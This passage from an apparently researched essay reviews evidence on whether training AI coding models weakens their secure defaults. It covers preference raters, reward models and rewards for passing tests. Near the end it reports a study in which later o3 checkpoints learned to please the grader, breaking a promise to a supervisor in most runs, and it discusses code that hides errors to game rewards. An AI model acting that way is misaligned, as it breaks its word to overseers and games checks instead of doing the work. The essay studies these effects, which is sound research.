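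The other experiment used training data with no code in it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on sets of 2,000 online comments, either harmless or toxic. They report that harmless comments increased the rate of vulnerabilities by 16% in relative terms and toxic ones by 34%, while the models wrote working code as well as before.

Wu and colleagues' "vulnerability" rate combines warnings from Bandit, which looks for security problems, and Pylint, a general checker for errors and bad practice in Python. The increase is less alarming than it first appears because much of it came from Pylint. After one round of training on toxic comments, for example, Llama's combined rate rose from 14.4% to 18.4%, but its Bandit rate fell from 1.2% to 0.95%. Across all 16 fine-tuned versions, the Bandit rate rose in 12, by at most 2.3 percentage points, and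 fell in 4.

There may be a small real effect in those figures, but the models were solving HumanEval exercises, which are short puzzles with few opportunities for a security mistake. Nor did correctness always hold up, since three of the five Llama versions solved fewer problems at the first attempt than the original. If unrelated training does weaken secure habits, that is damage rather than a trade, because reading online comments does nothing to make a coding model more helpful. (Deliberately training a model on insecure code, to see what other behaviour changes, is a different question.)

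### Preference training

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, come closest to the missing comparison for preference training. They applied direct preference optimization to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. They measured correctness, speed, and qualities such as readability and style, but they did not test security, even though their introductory example is a function that stores passwords in plain text.

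Their training pairs would not have taught much security either. To train for correctness, they had each model write several answers to a request, ran the answers, and paired one that passed, as the better answer, with one that failed, as the worse. Answers A and B to the invoice request could both pass, so either could be used as the better answer. The training would favour the ownership check only if answers without it happened to fail more often.

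The study does show that preference training can weaken an ability. With this training, Llama-3-8B's base version improved from 37% to 53% on HumanEval, but its instruction-tuned version fell from 61% to 56%. More than half of that drop occurred in a preliminary step, in which the model imitated the better answers. If training meant to improve correctness can reduce it, training that ignores security could plausibly reduce security too. The effect also depended on the starting version, so testing only one would have been misleading about whether this training helps Llama.

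A similar pattern appears in a test of a different kind of safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures how often OLMo 3 7B gives unsafe answers to harmful requests at successive stages of training. On one test, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.9% for the finished conversational model. But the rate was even lower after instruction tuning. Preference training then raised it, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of the increase. So a model can become safer at one stage and lose some of that safety at the next, and comparing only the base and finished models would miss the loss.

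Refusing a harmful request is very different from adding an ownership check that nobody asked for, because developers train for refusals directly and a refusal is easy to see in the answer. The result is a reason to test secure defaults after every training stage, but it doesn't predict what those tests would find.

### Newer models against older ones

Without tests of the same model at different stages of training, we can compare successive generations of models, though this is less direct evidence. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4o on coding tasks without asking for secure code. On the SecCodePLT benchmark, 15.0% of GPT-4o's answers contained the flaw that the task was designed to expose, compared with 7.7% of GPT-3.5's. On SecurityEval, the figures were 25.6% and 12.4%. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote flawed code more often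 than the older CodeLlama-7B on all three benchmarks used in the paper.

Mou and colleagues tested the same four models and found the opposite. In their completion tasks, 73% of GPT-4o's programs were secure, against 63% of GPT-3.5's. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% and CodeLlama-7B scored 68%. Even on Yan and colleagues' third benchmark, CyberSecEval, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5. Whether security rose or fell between these generations depends on the test.

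In Mou and colleagues' test, whether security improved along with helpfulness also depended on the developer. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the smaller conversational models improved on both, from 15% to 73% on HumanEval and from 56% to 76% on security. From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2, the 7-billion-parameter models improved from 28% to 64% on HumanEval but fell from 79% to 70% on security.

Neither family can show what caused the change, because a new generation usually has new pretraining data as well as new tuning. Yan and colleagues therefore call their comparison observational. The cause of the recent gains on SusVibes is unclear for the same reason.

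### How to run the missing test

The Allen Institute for AI has released OLMo 3 checkpoints that are well suited to a before-and-after test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters and from the same base model. One training path goes through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to a conversational model, and a parallel path leads to a reasoning model. Six more checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, including two trained with rewards for code.

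Researchers would need ordinary programming tasks that do not mention security, each with tests of both whether the code works and whether it is secure. The invoice task would include a test that logs in as a second customer. It would also include the definition of the invoice table, which shows that invoices have owners. Researchers should report results separately for each type of flaw.

If the base model gets a half-finished file and the tuned model gets a chat message, any difference in security may come from the format rather than the training. Every checkpoint should therefore complete the same half-finished files. The tuned checkpoints can then repeat the tasks as chat requests, which is closer to how people use them.

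A second difficulty is that training changes which tasks a model can do. Suppose the base model can write only simple endpoints, while the tuned model can also write complicated ones, which offer more chances for a mistake. The share of working code that is secure might then fall even if the tuned model's code is just as secure on the tasks both models can do. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the models on those shared tasks as well as on the secure-and-correct rate for the whole set.

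The test must also be large. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take around 1,500 independent tasks per checkpoint for the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for every checkpoint would reduce that number, but the 80 tasks in Veracode's test would probably be too few.

Each checkpoint should also do the tasks with a security reminder. If the ownership check becomes rarer without the reminder but stays as common with it, then training has weakened the model's habit of adding the check but not its ability to do so. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes such a split plausible. It follows one of the OLMo 3 models through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but the researchers found no clear decline in how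 well they could read the same information from the model's internal activity.

If the ownership check became rarer after preference training, that would show when the change happened but not why, because each stage brings new data as well as a new method. To find out why, researchers would have to repeat the stage from the same starting checkpoint and change one thing. One copy could train on the original comparisons, and another on a version in which the preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. If the check became rarer only in the first copy, a preference for a certain length would be the likely cause. For reinforcement learning, one copy could be rewarded for passing ordinary tests and another for passing tests that include the second customer. Training each copy several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

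Outside researchers can repeat these stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the institute's published instruction-tuning, preference-training and reinforcement-learning scripts for the older OLMo 2 on an altered model and a control. The paper studied whether one can tell what text a model has trained on, but a security experiment could use the same design.

Results from a model with 7 billion parameters may not hold for one a hundred times larger. To check, the companies that train the largest models could run the same tasks on a checkpoint saved after each training stage, and they could publish the security rates without releasing the models.

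## Do raters, users and reward models notice missing security?

People who compare two pieces of code often miss that one of them is insecure, even when researchers ask them to look. In the most direct test, developers judged 207 pairs in which one program had a known vulnerability, and about three times in four they called the two programs equally secure. When they saw a difference, they were usually right about which program was safer. Training on judgements like these would reward security only weakly, so a modest visible advantage in the less secure program could outweigh it.

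### Turning comparisons into a reward

Raters say which of two answers they prefer, but training needs a number for each answer. Developers commonly get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors by the results of their contests. It gives every answer a reward, *r*, and assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

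P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of comparisons, and if it is higher by 3, A wins 95%.

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified to output one number instead of text. To fit it, they have it score both answers in a comparison and then calculate a loss:

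loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss, averaged over many thousands of comparisons. If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69, and training raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the other's. If the chosen answer's reward is already 3 points higher, the loss is only 0.05, and training changes the rewards only slightly.

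Suppose raters prefer one kind of answer to another in a share *p* of comparisons. The reward model's average loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If raters can't see a difference, *p* is about 50% and that gap is about zero, even if the difference is a security flaw that leaks a customer's invoice.

Direct preference optimization uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It measures an answer's reward by how much more probable the coding model makes that answer than it did before this stage of training. Whatever raters fail to notice therefore affects both methods.

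### Eighteen developers and 207 pairs

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured how often developers pick the better of two programs. To make the security pairs, they took Python code in which a static analysis tool had found a vulnerability, had GPT-4o fix it, and ran the tool again to confirm the fix. For each pair, GPT-4o also wrote a request that favoured neither version. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 207 of these pairs, plus 660 in which one program is wrong and 352 in which one is slower.

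Three of eighteen software developers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. A tie counted as half a correct answer, so guessing would score 50%. The last column of this table excludes ties.

| What differs | Score | Ties | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | about 19% | 93% |
| Speed | 74.9% | about 11% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | 87% |

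The security score is low almost entirely because the developers rated 153 of the 207 pairs as ties. In the other 54, they chose the secure program about 47 times. When they had a preference, it was more reliable for security than for speed. Most of the time they did not see the flaw, so these results don't suggest that developers like insecure code.

The developers were also unaware that they had missed anything. They reported high or very high confidence in all of their security judgements and spent about nine minutes on a typical pair.

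In one pair, both programs look up a running process by its number. One uses the Python function `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so an attacker can supply a command in place of the number. The other uses `subprocess.run`, which here bypasses the shell and treats the attacker's input as plain text. All three developers preferred the `os.popen` version. In a correctness pair, all three overlooked that the request asked for lower-case letters. Developers presumably miss unwritten requirements more often than written ones.

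In ordinary use, raters might do worse than 59.7%. Liu and colleagues asked these developers to judge security, whereas raters often choose the answer they would rather use. The flaws were also ones that a static analysis tool can find in the code itself, but a rater who saw Answers A and B from the invoice example might not know that invoices have owners. However, these developers were generalists, and security specialists would probably have noticed more.

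### How easily other qualities outweigh security

The formula converts these scores into reward gaps. For correctness, log(0.849 / 0.151) is about 1.73. For security, log(0.597 / 0.403) is about 0.39, less than a quarter of the correctness gap.

Suppose a rater compares a program that works but is insecure with one that is secure but has a bug. If the gaps add, the insecure program is ahead by 1.73 − 0.39 = 1.34, and the rater would prefer it about 79% of the time. Preferring the program that works is often reasonable. But raters can judge only what they see, so they would prefer an insecure program just as often if it only looked more correct by the same amount.

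This calculation is an illustration, because nobody in the study judged pairs that differed in both correctness and security, and the scores average over easy and hard pairs. The result also depends on how ties are handled. The basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so a developer might discard them. The gaps would then be about 2.6 for correctness and 1.9 for security, and the insecure program would win 66% of the time. But the larger security gap would describe only the quarter of pairs in which raters noticed a difference, and the reward model would learn nothing about security from the rest.

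More worryingly, any feature that wins 60% of comparisons by itself is enough to cancel a gap of 0.39. A clearer explanation or a tidier layout might well win that often.

If Answers A and B differed only in the ownership check, the faint preference would favour B, and training would make the check slightly more common. That fits the "not taught" explanation, in which training barely affects security. The check would become rarer only if answers containing it were worse on average in some way that raters notice. For example, Answer B rejects some inputs, and a rater who mistyped an invoice number might mistake the error page for a bug.

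### What votes on code do track

Users of the website LMArena see answers from two models to the same request and vote for one. Its coding section rates models using more than 800,000 of these votes. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Vibe Checker*, investigated what these ratings reflect.

The researchers gave 31 models ordinary programming problems and measured how often the code passed its tests. They also added instructions about how to write the code, such as a maximum line length or a documentation format, and checked whether the models complied. They then calculated which mixture of the two scores best matched the LMArena ratings.

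A mixture of the scores for instruction following and correctness matched the ratings better than either score alone. For realistic programming tasks, the best weight on instruction following was 40% by one measure of correlation and 70% by another. Instruction following alone matched the ratings better than correctness alone on those tasks, but correctness matched them better on programming contest problems. Zhong and colleagues also note that rankings from Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code suggestions while they work, have weak or negative correlations with scores on popular tests of correctness.

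None of this shows that voters ignore security. The study's 30 instructions cover style, logic, documentation, error handling and library choice, but no category is devoted to security. Security scores might also correlate with the ratings, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Anyone with security scores for the same models could check this, but a correlation would not show that voters had noticed the flaws.

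The study does show that votes go to models that do what users ask, but users don't ask for implicit requirements. Sometimes a request conflicts with an implicit requirement such as security. One of the original requests behind CodePrefBench asked for a "SHA1 hash", a short fingerprint of data computed with a method that experts no longer consider secure. DeepSeek V2.5, acting as the judge, preferred the insecure program because it matched the request. Liu and colleagues reworded the request to avoid naming the weak method.

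Length is harder to interpret. LMArena corrects its default ratings for style, including answer length, because style can sway votes regardless of substance. Answer B's extra length could help or hurt it, perhaps depending on whether the length looks like thoroughness or clutter.

### Model judges with and without a criterion

Developers also use language models as judges because people are slow and expensive. In CodePrefBench, the three developers spent a combined average of 23 minutes on each pair, which Liu and colleagues priced at $6.10 using California's minimum wage.

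When instructed to judge security, several models from 2024 did far better than the developers on the security pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 99%. On correctness, these two scored 66% and 69%, compared with 85% for the developers. Many of the vulnerabilities involved well-known risky functions or outdated methods, which a model can recognise without working out what the whole program does.

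The models do less well if nobody mentions security. Liu and colleagues trained their own judges, called CodeFavor, on about 62,000 pairs of programs. These models take a request, two programs and a criterion such as security. The researchers then tried leaving the criterion blank:

| Judge | Security: criterion given | Security: left blank | Correctness: criterion given | Correctness: left blank |
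|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) | 95.2% | 82.6% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Based on Mistral 7B | 91.8% | 73.9% | 59.5% | 55.0% |

With a blank criterion, the two judges' scores on security fell by 13 and 18 points, much more than their scores on correctness. The blank may have disrupted their judgments because their training examples all included a criterion, but that alone would not explain why one judge's correctness score rose slightly. More likely, the judges give security less weight by default. A general criterion that was not specific to security was enough to bring their security scores back to 92.3% and 91.8%.

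The instructions used to make CodeFavor's training data give a small example of how security gets lost. For about two thirds of the pairs, a larger model criticised and improved a smaller model's code. Its instructions mentioned security vulnerabilities but also told it not to worry about "trivial pitfalls like missing type hints, docstrings, input validation, etc." Input validation is one of Answer B's two protections, although ignoring it may be a sensible way to avoid nitpicking in the short exercises in this dataset.

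Comments in the code can also mislead these judges. Liu and colleagues normally removed them. When they left them in, accuracy on correctness fell by 4 points for one judge and 6 for the other, while security scores barely changed. But when the training data also had comments, the smaller judge's security score dropped from 91.8% to 79.2%, while the larger one's stayed at about 95%. They suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing.

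### Reward models in 2026

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, May 2026) reports a much larger test of reward models, using about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. The pairs test correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

About 990 of the pairs concern security, and more than three quarters of those come from changes that programmers made to public projects. The researchers used several language models to confirm that each change was a security fix. They then had a model write a request that a developer might equally well answer with the old code or the new. The request should not reveal that security matters, so the pairs are a reasonable test of implicit requirements.

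All 45 existing reward models in their results were worse at judging security than correctness. The median score was 80% for correctness and 64% for security, and only one model scored above 75% on security. The table shows a few of the 45, followed by two of the reward models the researchers trained themselves. The last column covers 173 of the pairs from CodePrefBench. The eighteen developers scored 59.7% on the full set of those pairs.

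| Reward model | Correctness | Security | Security pairs from CodePrefBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 73.3% | 60.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 75.0% | 65.9% |
| CodeScaler-8B (made for code) | 87.4% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| AceCodeRM-32B (made for code) | 73.7% | 49.6% | 52.0% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
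| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 94.6% | 96.0% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are "largely unusable" for judging qualities such as security. That is fair for AceCodeRM-32B, which did about as well as chance, but too harsh for the best of them. A model that prefers the secure version three times in four provides a signal, though a noisy one.

Much of the weakness seems to come from the training comparisons. The researchers trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on different sets:

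| Training comparisons | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 75.6% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| All five qualities, without naming the criterion | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| All five qualities, usually naming the criterion | 91.8% | 93.3% |

Training on comparisons about correctness alone gave the model a security score close to that of the best existing models. Adding comparisons about the other qualities raised that score by about 16 points and did not make the model any worse at judging correctness, so developers don't have to choose between security and correctness at this stage. Leaving out the name of the criterion lowered the score by only about a point, far less than in CodeFavor, perhaps because this version had never depended on it.

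Some of the improvement may be specific to the test. The researchers collected much of the training data the same way as the test data, though from older changes in different projects. Security fixes also tend to add code, as Melo and colleagues found, so a model could often pick the fixed version by preferring the longer one.

A high score also doesn't show how much reward a model gives for security, because it records only which program gets the higher reward, not the size of the difference. A reward model that always added 0.1 for an ownership check and 2 for a friendly explanation would get every security pair right, but a coding model trained on its rewards would gain twenty times as much from the explanation. The coding model might learn to provide both if it could, but if the check made the explanation slightly worse, it would probably learn to omit the check.

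Superficial changes to code can greatly change these rewards. Paul and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered with tricks meant to fool automatic judges. Athene-RM-70B, the existing model with the best security score, picked the correct program only 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the programming language. Themis-RM-32B did so 81% to 83% of the time. These pairs test correctness, but there is no obvious reason why judgements of security would be harder to fool.

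### Users who trusted insecure code

Unlike raters, users have a task to finish and can run the code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model (not the company's later coding tool of the same name).

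The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed. On a database task, for example, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. The overall result is less certain. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience and training, the difference had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

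On every task, participants who had the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than those who didn't. Among participants with the assistant, those who trusted it more tended to give less secure answers. On a task about restricting access to files, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant's security at 4.0 out of 5, while those with secure answers rated it at 1.5. One participant explained, "Yes I trust [the AI], it used library functions."

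Other studies have had mixed results on whether assistants make users' code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. One, with 58 students, found at most 10% more critical security bugs with an assistant. The other, with 25 students and professionals, found that an assistant improved security only on more complex problems.

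Their own experiment used 44 professional developers and GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each developer did one task with Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, which involved getting permission to read a user's Gmail account, 10 of 22 developers produced working code without Copilot, compared with 20 of 22 with it. Security did not change significantly, and none of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

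People again failed to notice missing security. Mousavi and colleagues had told the 44 developers that they would assess the code's security, but only two deliberately raised security with Copilot. Afterwards, developers said they had not solved the task securely for only 3 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 8 of the 44 written without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers overestimated the security of their code both with and without Copilot, which suggests that AI is not the only cause of the problem.

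These habits could affect training if a company treats accepted code as good code. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants copied the assistant's suggestions most often on the database task, where the assistant often introduced a security flaw by joining pieces of text into an SQL command. Participants without security experience copied 25% of its suggestions on that task, compared with 7% for those with experience. A coding model trained on those choices would learn mainly from the inexperienced participants, who were less able to spot the flaw.

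### From public tests to commercial models

Companies do not publish the comparisons they use to train commercial coding models, or most of their reward models. The claim that commercial training overlooks missing security, as these developers and open reward models do, is therefore an inference. It is plausible because raters who don't notice a flaw can't mark code down for it, whoever collects their ratings.

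To catch missing security, companies can hire security specialists as raters, show raters a scanner's output, or add security to the checklist that a model judge follows. Paul and colleagues note that developers training models on code mostly rely on running the code rather than on reward models, which would make it matter less what raters miss. Outsiders can't tell whether preference data contributed to the 2026 gains on SusVibes.

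A company could easily test how its own reward model treats security. It would score many pairs like Answers A and B, identical except for the ownership check, and record how much the check adds to the reward. It would then measure how much a few friendly comments add to the reward for the same code. If the comments add more than the check, training a coding model on these rewards could make secure defaults rarer, and the company can correct the rewards first.

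## What does a model learn when the reward is passing tests?

Training a model to pass tests reinforces whatever helps its code pass. This puts no pressure on security if secure and insecure programs pass equally often, but it makes secure programs rarer if they fail even slightly more often. That seems to have happened in small models. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), test-based reinforcement learning cut the share of one model's database programs with no detected flaw from 88% to 6%. On a broader set of tasks, the same kind of training cut the share only from 39% to 35%.

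### Why developers use tests

Developers mostly reward coding models for passing tests, which a computer can run on thousands of attempts without a paid rater. A confident explanation also doesn't help a broken program pass. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends tests as the main reward for teaching models to fix bugs, with learned preferences only as a supplement.

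However, writing tests for a large and varied set of requests is often infeasible because thorough tests are so expensive, according to *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. Developers can have language models write the tests, but Paul and colleagues warn that these tests may be brittle or wrong.

Tests also need code that runs by itself, which is rare in real projects because most code depends on other software. A model may therefore practice largely on self-contained puzzles that have little to protect, such as customers, logins or databases. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) gave three open models contest-style programming problems, and between 96% and nearly 100% of the programs triggered no security warnings. They then trained a small model with a reward for passing tests and avoiding warnings. The static analysis tool Bandit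 gave no warnings for the model's programs on 20 test problems, either before or after this training, so the experiment could not show an effect on security.

Even when a task involves something worth protecting, tests usually supply the kind of input the program expects. So Answers A and B both pass a test that logs in as the invoice's owner.

A strong agent can do well on such tests while writing a lot of insecure code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on SusVibes using the coding tool OpenCode. The agent met the functional standard on 93.0% of tasks and the security standard on 28.5%. If the reward had depended only on the functional standard, at least 64% of its attempts would have earned full credit despite failing the security standard.

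### Eight attempts at the invoice endpoint

In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same request and training compares them with each other. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the formula for each attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

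Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts at the invoice endpoint pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If some fail for reasons unrelated to security, secure attempts are no more likely to fail than insecure ones. The effects on security then tend to cancel out over many tasks, although the rate of secure code may still drift by chance.

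Training discourages a protection when it causes a test to fail. Suppose the business stores refunds as invoices with negative numbers, and one test requests invoice −17. Four of the eight attempts are insecure, like Answer A, and pass because they insert whatever they receive into the database command. The other four are secure. Three of them check the number by converting it with Python's `int`, which accepts −17, so they pass too. The fourth accepts only digits, as Answer B does, so it returns an error and fails.

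| Attempts | Reward for each | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Four insecure | 1 | +0.125 |
| Three secure, accept −17 | 1 | +0.125 |
| One secure, rejects −17 | 0 | −0.875 |

The group's mean reward is 7/8, or 0.875. The secure attempts average 0.75, which is 0.125 below the mean, and the insecure attempts average 1, which is 0.125 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these gaps but not their direction.

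Rejecting −17 is a real bug, so the model should learn to avoid it, but training could make other behaviors rarer too. The model might learn only to validate numbers less strictly, because training also raises the probability of the three secure attempts that passed. If the update instead makes the model less likely to validate input in general, or to include the ownership check that came with the validation, secure code becomes rarer. A careless test that creates an invoice without recording an owner could do more damage, because every attempt with a proper ownership check would fail.

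A developer could counter this pressure by adding a bonus, *b*, to the reward for every secure attempt. Secure attempts would then average 0.75 + *b*, while insecure ones would still average 1, so training would favour secure attempts only if *b* were greater than 0.25. A smaller bonus would slow the decline without reversing it. In general, the bonus must be larger than the difference between the average test rewards of insecure and secure attempts.

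The 0.25 threshold depends on several assumptions:

- **The bonus goes to every secure attempt, even one that fails the tests.** If only working attempts can earn it, the secure average becomes 0.75 × (1 + *b*), and *b* must exceed one third.
- **The developer can tell which attempts are secure.** If a scanner misses some flaws and flags some safe code, the bonus has to be larger.
- **One failed test costs the whole reward.** If the reward is the share of tests passed, and −17 is one test in ten, the failing attempt earns 0.9 and any bonus above 0.025 is enough.
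- **Secure code becomes more or less common as a single habit.** In a real model, an update from one task also affects how the model handles others.

The mix of attempts doesn't change the threshold, but it does change how strong the pressure is. Soubki and colleagues show that the change in how common a trait is equals a covariance, which measures how closely the trait goes together with the outputs that training makes more probable. If each attempt's probability changes in proportion to its reward minus the mean, the pressure on security is proportional to

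*q*(1 − *q*) × (average reward of secure attempts − average reward of insecure attempts)

where *q* is the share of attempts that are secure. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 1), or −0.0625. If *q* is zero, so is the pressure. Even a generous bonus can't directly reinforce an ownership check that the model never writes.

Their experiment shows how strong such side effects can be. A model with 0.5 billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from "another person", and earned a reward only for correct answers. If the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. If they were right only 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on it. When the training suggestions were often right, following them often earned the reward, even though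 the reward was only for correctness.

### Security before and after training on tests

Yao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether this happens to security. As one comparison in a larger study, they trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open model from 2024 that had already been instruction-tuned. The reward was the share of unit tests the model's program passed, or −1 if the program did not run.

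The researchers used two sets of tasks. SafeSQL consists of database queries that a careless programmer could leave open to SQL injection, with 339 tasks for training and 85 for testing. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of software weakness (CWEs), with 655 tasks for training and 164 for testing. They used a static analysis tool they had built to check whether each program was secure.

| Tasks and model size | Working | No flaw detected | Both |
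|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, 0.5 billion parameters | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 20% → 2% |
| SafeSQL, 3 billion | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 27% → 6% |
| SafeSQL, 7 billion | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 59% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5 billion | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 4% → 9% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3 billion | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 11% → 21% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7 billion | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 11% → 29% |

In the SafeSQL results, training made the code more likely to work but less likely to be secure. Before training, the largest model wrote 55 working programs for the 85 tasks, and 50 of them were also secure. After training, it wrote 74 working programs, but only 3 were secure. Broken code can't explain the drop in security, because nearly all of the working programs were secure before training.

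On SecCodePLT+, by contrast, the secure-and-correct rate rose at all three model sizes, but only because many more programs worked. For the largest model, 18 of 49 working programs were secure before training and 47 of 128 afterwards, which is 37% both times, as the "not taught" explanation predicts. But in the two smaller models, the share of working programs that were secure fell, from 39% to 27% and from 29% to 12%.

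Yao and colleagues don't explain why SafeSQL was so much worse, but safe queries may have been a little harder to get right. In one of their examples, the user's input arrives as text. If a program pastes `100` into the SQL command, it becomes a number, but if the program passes it separately, which is the secure method, it stays text unless the program converts it. SQLite, the database in that example, treats any text as larger than any number in some comparisons, so a secure program that doesn't convert the input could return the wrong rows and fail the tests.

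The functional tests did not require insecure code, though. When half of the reward came from security tests, the largest model ended up with 85% of its SafeSQL programs working and 89% secure. A small difference in how often secure and insecure programs pass would be enough to produce the collapse if it were repeated over many updates.

Several things limit how far these figures apply to other models. The researchers designed their detector to catch as many flaws as possible, at the risk of false alarms, so it might flag a program that converts the input to a number and then pastes it into the command, which is poor style but not exploitable. They report one figure for each condition, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They also used small models and trained them on a few hundred tasks that closely resembled the test, whereas commercial training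 covers far more.

Other experiments add little evidence on this question. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) report results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the rewards came from a reward model instead of tests. The model's security rate rose from 76% to 85% on one benchmark, while its secure-and-correct rate on C and C++ tasks fell from 29% to 27%. Le and colleagues trained models with tests, but always included a security reward, so we can't separate the effect of the tests from the effect of that reward.

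The evidence that rewarding models for passing tests can make their code less secure is therefore stronger than the evidence about how large the effect is. There are good reasons to expect tests to penalise some protections, and security collapsed in one experiment. But although developers are rapidly increasing the computing they devote to reinforcement learning, as Soubki and colleagues note, the best secure-and-correct rate on SusVibes has roughly doubled this year. If tests are making commercial models' code less secure, something else in their training is improving its security by more.

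### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also make a model more responsive to the grader, the automated process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about coding style, deliberately choosing styles with no right answer. Some copies read that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and others read the reverse. If the first group then uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over users'.

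Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference over a conflicting one more often than earlier checkpoints did, whether the conflicting preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Results changed much less between checkpoints when the grader was not involved. The model also faced a more consequential choice, in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

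This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and it includes no measure of security, so it is only indirectly relevant to secure defaults. A model that writes code for the grader has a reason to add an ownership check when it expects a test for one, but not when it expects only functional tests. Occasional security tests might then make its code more secure in general, or only on tasks that look like tests. The eight-attempt example doesn't depend on this, because rewards can make secure code rarer even if the model has no concept of a grader.

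### Code that hides its errors

Programmers also complain that trained models write too much defensive code, which seems hard to reconcile with missing protections. But people use "defensive" for two nearly opposite habits. One is to catch every error and carry on:

```python
try:
    row = find_invoice(number)
    return jsonify(dict(row))
except Exception:
    return jsonify({})
```

If the database is down, this code returns an empty invoice and reports success, so the page appears to work. Answer B instead stops and returns an error when it receives a bad number.

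Some reward schemes score a program higher for hiding an error than for crashing. Sijwali and Saha gave a program 0.2 if it was valid Python but crashed, and 0.6 if it ran and printed anything, even if it failed every test. Catching the error and printing a placeholder would therefore triple the reward. In Yao and colleagues' scheme, a program that crashed scored −1 and one that ran but gave only wrong answers scored 0. Rewards like these could also discourage a model from writing checks that reject bad input by raising an error.

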